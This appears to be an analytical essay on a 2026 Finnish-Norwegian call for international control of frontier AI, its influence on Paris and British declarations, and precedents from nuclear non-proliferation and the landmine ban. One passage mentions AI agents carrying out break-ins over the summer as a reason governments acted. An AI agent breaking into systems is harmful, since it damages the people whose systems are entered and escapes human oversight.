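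Stubb and Støre probably left out a request for a pause to win signatures, though neither has said so publicly. With one, they might have had far fewer signatories. The Emirates are building giant American-backed data centres, and Wong wants Singapore to profit from AI. Poorer countries worry more about being shut out of the technology than about how fast it develops, which probably explains the promise not to widen the gap in access to its benefits.

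Støre told the newspaper VG that concerns among people in the AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison conveys his ambition, but that agency grew out of a 1953 proposal by an American president, Dwight Eisenhower. Støre and Stubb have so far asked UN members only to explore the idea, and the current American president opposes it.

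On NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, an interviewer asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call like this changes. He conceded that the question was fair and answered that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it has, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. His answer is honest in implying that Norway uses diplomacy because it has nothing stronger, but it doesn't show whether diplomacy works.

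Finland and Norway also have a practical reason to work through the G7 and the G20. Both groups include the United States, the G20 also includes China, and each is small enough to negotiate a detailed text. But neither Nordic country has its own seat in either group, so another participant has to introduce the proposal. Canada and Germany, which signed, belong to both groups. Australia, South Africa and Türkiye belong to the G20, and the EU takes part in both. The proposal therefore has several supporters in these groups, though any one opponent in the G20 can still block it.

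Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told journalists that seeking a global agreement is too slow because negotiations take years while the companies carry on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer hacking, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. This is a fair criticism of von der Leyen, whose Commission can already fine developers, but less so of Norway, which has no leading developer to prosecute.

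### What happened after the launch

WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement the same day and repeated its request for a new institution almost word for word. He was already concerned about AI, having named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats five days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). His support helps keep the proposal on the UN's agenda, but he can't make any government adopt it.

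Donald Trump addressed the General Assembly the next day and said that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Stubb has better access to Trump than most European leaders, and the two played golf together in Florida in 2025. Trump has shown no sign that this access has softened his view of international AI rules.

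The Nordic statement may not have prompted the incident channel with China or the White House accord with its outside auditors, although both American moves came later that month, only days after the statement asked for shared incident reports and independent evaluation. Washington and Beijing had been planning AI talks since May and pledged more of them on 20 September, the day before the launch in New York. Amodei had already called for outside evaluators.

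The Nordic wording on human control also resembles China's, but China's is three years older.

The signatories themselves have changed little that would affect developers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was asked on 23 September, the week Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the statement, whether Canada was taking a leading role in setting international rules. He pointed to domestic legislation and to the government's investment in Yoshua Bengio's research.

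### Paris, London and the Nordic text

The best evidence of influence is the declaration of 9 November, published in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories list five efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it: the Nordic "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting on AI at Évian in June, and a Security Council meeting on 23 September. French officials therefore knew of the Nordic statement and thought it worth crediting.

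It is unclear how much they took from it, because diplomats normally acknowledge the pet projects of governments they want to sign, and Finland and Norway were both signing. The table compares Finland and Norway's requests with the Paris text and the four guardrails that Andy Burnham proposed for Britain's "Manchester Compact" on 30 November.

| | Finland and Norway, 21 September | Paris, 9 November | Britain, 30 November |
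|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release; independent evaluators with enough access | A common evaluation framework; independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Companies and governments share incidents and warning signs | Developers report them quickly |
| Common standards | Governments coordinate them | Shared technical standards and tools | Not among the four; AISI is to publish proposals |
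| Help for countries with few experts | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | A public repository of non-sensitive test results | Not among the four |
| New institution | UN members explore one | Signatories study a mechanism for cooperation | None; G20 leaders would adopt a compact |
| A dangerous model | States meet when it crosses a threshold | Developers build ways to switch it off | People can step in |
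| Pause | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |

The overlap is largest on testing and incident reporting, but that overlap is the weakest evidence of influence. Companies had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to test their models for severe risks, and governments had been discussing shared incident reports for years, so anyone drafting a statement on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 would have included both.

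The most distinctive Nordic idea was a body that calls governments together when a model crosses a threshold. Neither Paris nor London included it, though it is the part one would most expect to find if their officials had worked from the Nordic text. The nearest thing in the Paris declaration is a promise to share warnings "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats", as quoted in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. That promise includes no threshold or fixed procedure. Only Guterres repeated the Nordic version in full.

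The pattern of signatures in Paris is harder to interpret. Six governments are on every published list, and all of them except France, the host, had signed the Nordic statement seven weeks earlier. Stubb and Støre may have assembled a group that Macron could use, or the same few governments may be willing to sign any reasonable text about AI safety. Fifteen of the twenty countries that signed in September are missing from those lists, which makes the first explanation a bit less likely, since a real coalition would probably have signed together.

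Macron also had his own, older reasons. On 17 June, at the G7 summit in Évian, he urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to SecurityWeek. The White House had just barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, which overshadowed the discussion. ABC Color says the Paris meeting continued the contacts made at Évian. Carney was in a similar position. The day before the Nordic launch, standing beside Macron on the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, he said that leading AI countries must join forces on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

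The summer's break-ins by AI agents and the developers' own warnings prompted all of this, and the Nordic signatories cite both as their reasons for acting. When the same events alarm the Norwegian, French and British governments within a few weeks, all three will produce similar documents even if none of them reads the others'.

Britain is the more interesting case because it declined to sign in September and then proposed something similar. The first reports that Burnham would seek a global AI agreement through the G20 came within days of the Nordic launch, too soon for the launch to have prompted his plan unless Norwegian or Finnish officials had shown the British a draft. On 12 November, Micaelsen and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreeing to look for ways that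 "UK and Norwegian initiatives" can reinforce cooperation in international bodies. Presumably they meant the Nordic statement and the G20 plan, though they named neither. Burnham announced his guardrails 18 days later.

This shows that British officials listened to Norway at the right moment, but not that they changed anything as a result. The agreement's practical benefits seem to go mainly to Norway, since AISI will share what it knows about testing with AI Norway, its much newer counterpart. The agreement creates no legal obligations.

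Finland and Norway made one real gain by joining a larger country's initiative. No company had signed their September statement, although they had addressed its first request to companies. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the larger country's text, which had several of the same elements, alongside Finland, Norway and other governments. Stubb welcomed the presence of business leaders, according to Libnanews.

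An official in Paris or London saying that the Nordic text had changed a draft would count as proof of influence. So would a government that opposed an international institution in August supporting one in December and crediting the Finns. Neither appears to have happened yet.

### Playbooks, scientists and UN votes

Singapore has worked longer and more quietly. In 2022 it set up the Digital Forum of Small States, a branch of the Forum of Small States at the UN, to help members with digital policy. Through this forum, Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI playbook in September 2024. The playbook covers the problems of governments with few specialists, little data and small budgets, and collects examples of how members have handled these problems.

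Learning together helps an official in Fiji who has to write an AI policy with a staff of three, but it has no obvious effect on an AI developer in San Francisco. The hope is that it will have an indirect effect, because governments that have learned together will later vote and negotiate together. Few have done so on frontier AI so far, and only ten small states signed the Nordic statement.

Singapore's meetings of AI safety scientists have a better chance of reaching the United States and China, because scientists from both countries attend. The first took place in April 2025, when many researchers were already in Singapore for a large machine-learning conference. More than 100 people took part, including staff of leading American developers and academics from Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and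 controlling systems after deployment. Rivals can discuss these topics because none of them requires anyone to give up an advantage.

Singapore's scientists could help make a pause possible if they worked out how to verify that a training run had stopped, much as seismologists helped make the nuclear test ban possible by working out how to detect underground tests. But the seismologists were preparing for a treaty that governments said they wanted, whereas neither the US nor China has said it wants a pause. No developer or government appears to have changed its plans because of the Singapore Consensus.

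Joint testing of AI systems is probably a more promising route for small states. Singapore's AI safety institute has helped to lead joint testing exercises in the international network of such institutes, which includes the American one. The Paris signatories promised to use that network's work in their common evaluation framework. A test designed partly in Singapore could therefore end up in a framework that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to support. But Britain coordinates the network and would deserve much of the credit, and China isn't a member.

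Small states can win votes at the UN. Costa Rica, which has about five million people, joined Spain in leading the negotiations that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel published its first thematic brief, on safety and the loss of human control, on the day Stubb and Støre launched their statement. The UN can therefore study the problem over an American objection, though American companies can ignore its findings.

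Austria, with about nine million people, has tried to turn UN votes on autonomous weapons into binding rules. In December 2023 it led a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. There is still no treaty. It is easier to win a large majority for discussing a weapon than for giving it up, and the governments most likely to use it know that voting for discussion doesn't commit them to giving it up.

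### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons is the best precedent for Finland and Norway. In October 1958 Frank Aiken, foreign minister of a country of fewer than three million people, proposed that the UN General Assembly act to stop more countries from acquiring them. The United States was reluctant because it wanted to keep nuclear weapons on its allies' territory and perhaps share them. Aiken put a single paragraph of his proposal to the vote, got 37 votes in favour, none against and 44 abstentions, and withdrew the rest.

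Aiken reintroduced his resolution every year. The General Assembly passed versions of it in 1959 and 1960, with one of the superpowers abstaining each time, and adopted another unanimously in December 1961. By then Aiken had wording that both superpowers could accept. Nuclear powers would agree not to hand over *control* of their weapons, and other countries would agree not to make or acquire them. The United States could therefore keep its bombs in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them.

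The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and has the same basic structure. Aiken was the first to sign it. Ireland had supplied the idea, kept it on the agenda for years when the superpowers wouldn't, and found wording that made agreement possible.

The major powers did change their conduct. The United States dropped a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union strongly opposed. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today.

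But Ireland deserves only part of the credit for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China tested its first bomb in 1964, which frightened both superpowers, and the Soviet Union badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. The two might well have written such a treaty without Aiken, though perhaps later. The treaty also suited them because, on disarmament, it required only that they negotiate in good faith. The world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

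This is a reason to doubt that a pause could repeat Aiken's success. The closest equivalent in AI would be a deal in which the United States and China stop everyone else from building superintelligence but continue building it themselves. Small states could probably help bring about such a deal. But Stubb and Støre would need the American and Chinese leaders to accept a limit on their own developers, and Aiken never obtained anything like that. Even with the superpowers increasingly on his side, it took him three years to get a unanimous resolution and another six and a half to get a treaty.

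### Norway and the landmine ban

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines went much faster because its organisers stopped waiting for the great powers. Talks that required consensus had produced only weak limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 countries did so 14 months later.

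Canada, a middle power, led the effort to ban anti-personnel landmines, but Norway, a small state, did much of the work. Norway had already renounced the mines, and it helped pay for the campaign and hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. The conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. The United States joined the negotiations late and asked for concessions, including an exemption for the Korean border and a nine-year delay. The other countries refused, and President Bill Clinton announced that he wouldn't sign.

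The United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine ban treaty, but it still did a lot of good. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, legal trade nearly stopped, and the number of people killed or maimed each year fell sharply over the next 15 years. American forces hardly used the mines after 1991, although that restraint began before the treaty existed. In 2014 President Barack Obama promised not to use them outside Korea.

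The Mine Ban Treaty's restraint on governments was weakest when they felt threatened. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States agreed to send some to Ukraine in 2024. Several of Russia's neighbours then left the treaty, though Norway stayed in. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before Stubb asked the world for better control of AI.

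The more basic problem with the precedent is that a landmine ban makes people safer in each country that adopts it, even if other countries don't. Children in Mozambique are safer if Mozambique gives up mines, whatever Russia does. But nobody is any safer if Mozambique, Norway and Canada give up superintelligence, because none of them was about to build it. A two-thirds vote can stop the United States from weakening a treaty, but it can't bring American data centres under that treaty. Advocates could copy Norway's method to write a strict text quickly, but would then have to hope that public pressure moved the countries that stayed away.

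### The 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons

Supporters of a complete ban on nuclear weapons used Norway's method against very strong opposition. Norway hosted the first conference on the weapons' humanitarian effects in March 2013. Austria held another in 2014 and collected pledges from other governments to work for a ban. Ireland, Mexico, Brazil and others joined Austria in leading the push for negotiations, which Costa Rican diplomat Elayne Whyte Gómez chaired. Participating states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1 on 7 July 2017.

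The Netherlands, a NATO member, cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained. Norway took no part in the negotiations. It had already dropped out after a change of government and under American pressure on NATO members to oppose the treaty. A small state's diplomacy depends on who governs it and who protects it, and both Finland and Norway now rely on NATO.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has. Two months after it took effect, Britain raised the limit on its own stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. China has expanded its arsenal quickly since then. There is no good evidence that any nuclear-armed state has built or deployed fewer weapons, or made fewer nuclear threats, because of the treaty.

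Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would say it is too early to judge its effect, because they want to make the weapons shameful, and that takes generations. They may be right about nuclear weapons, which no government has used in war since 1945. But a plan that takes generations is a poor one for AI if developers' forecasts of AI progress are even roughly correct. A treaty against superintelligence signed by Ireland, Austria and Costa Rica, but not by the United States or China, could spend its first ten years gathering ratifications while the companies it was meant to stop trained several more generations of models.
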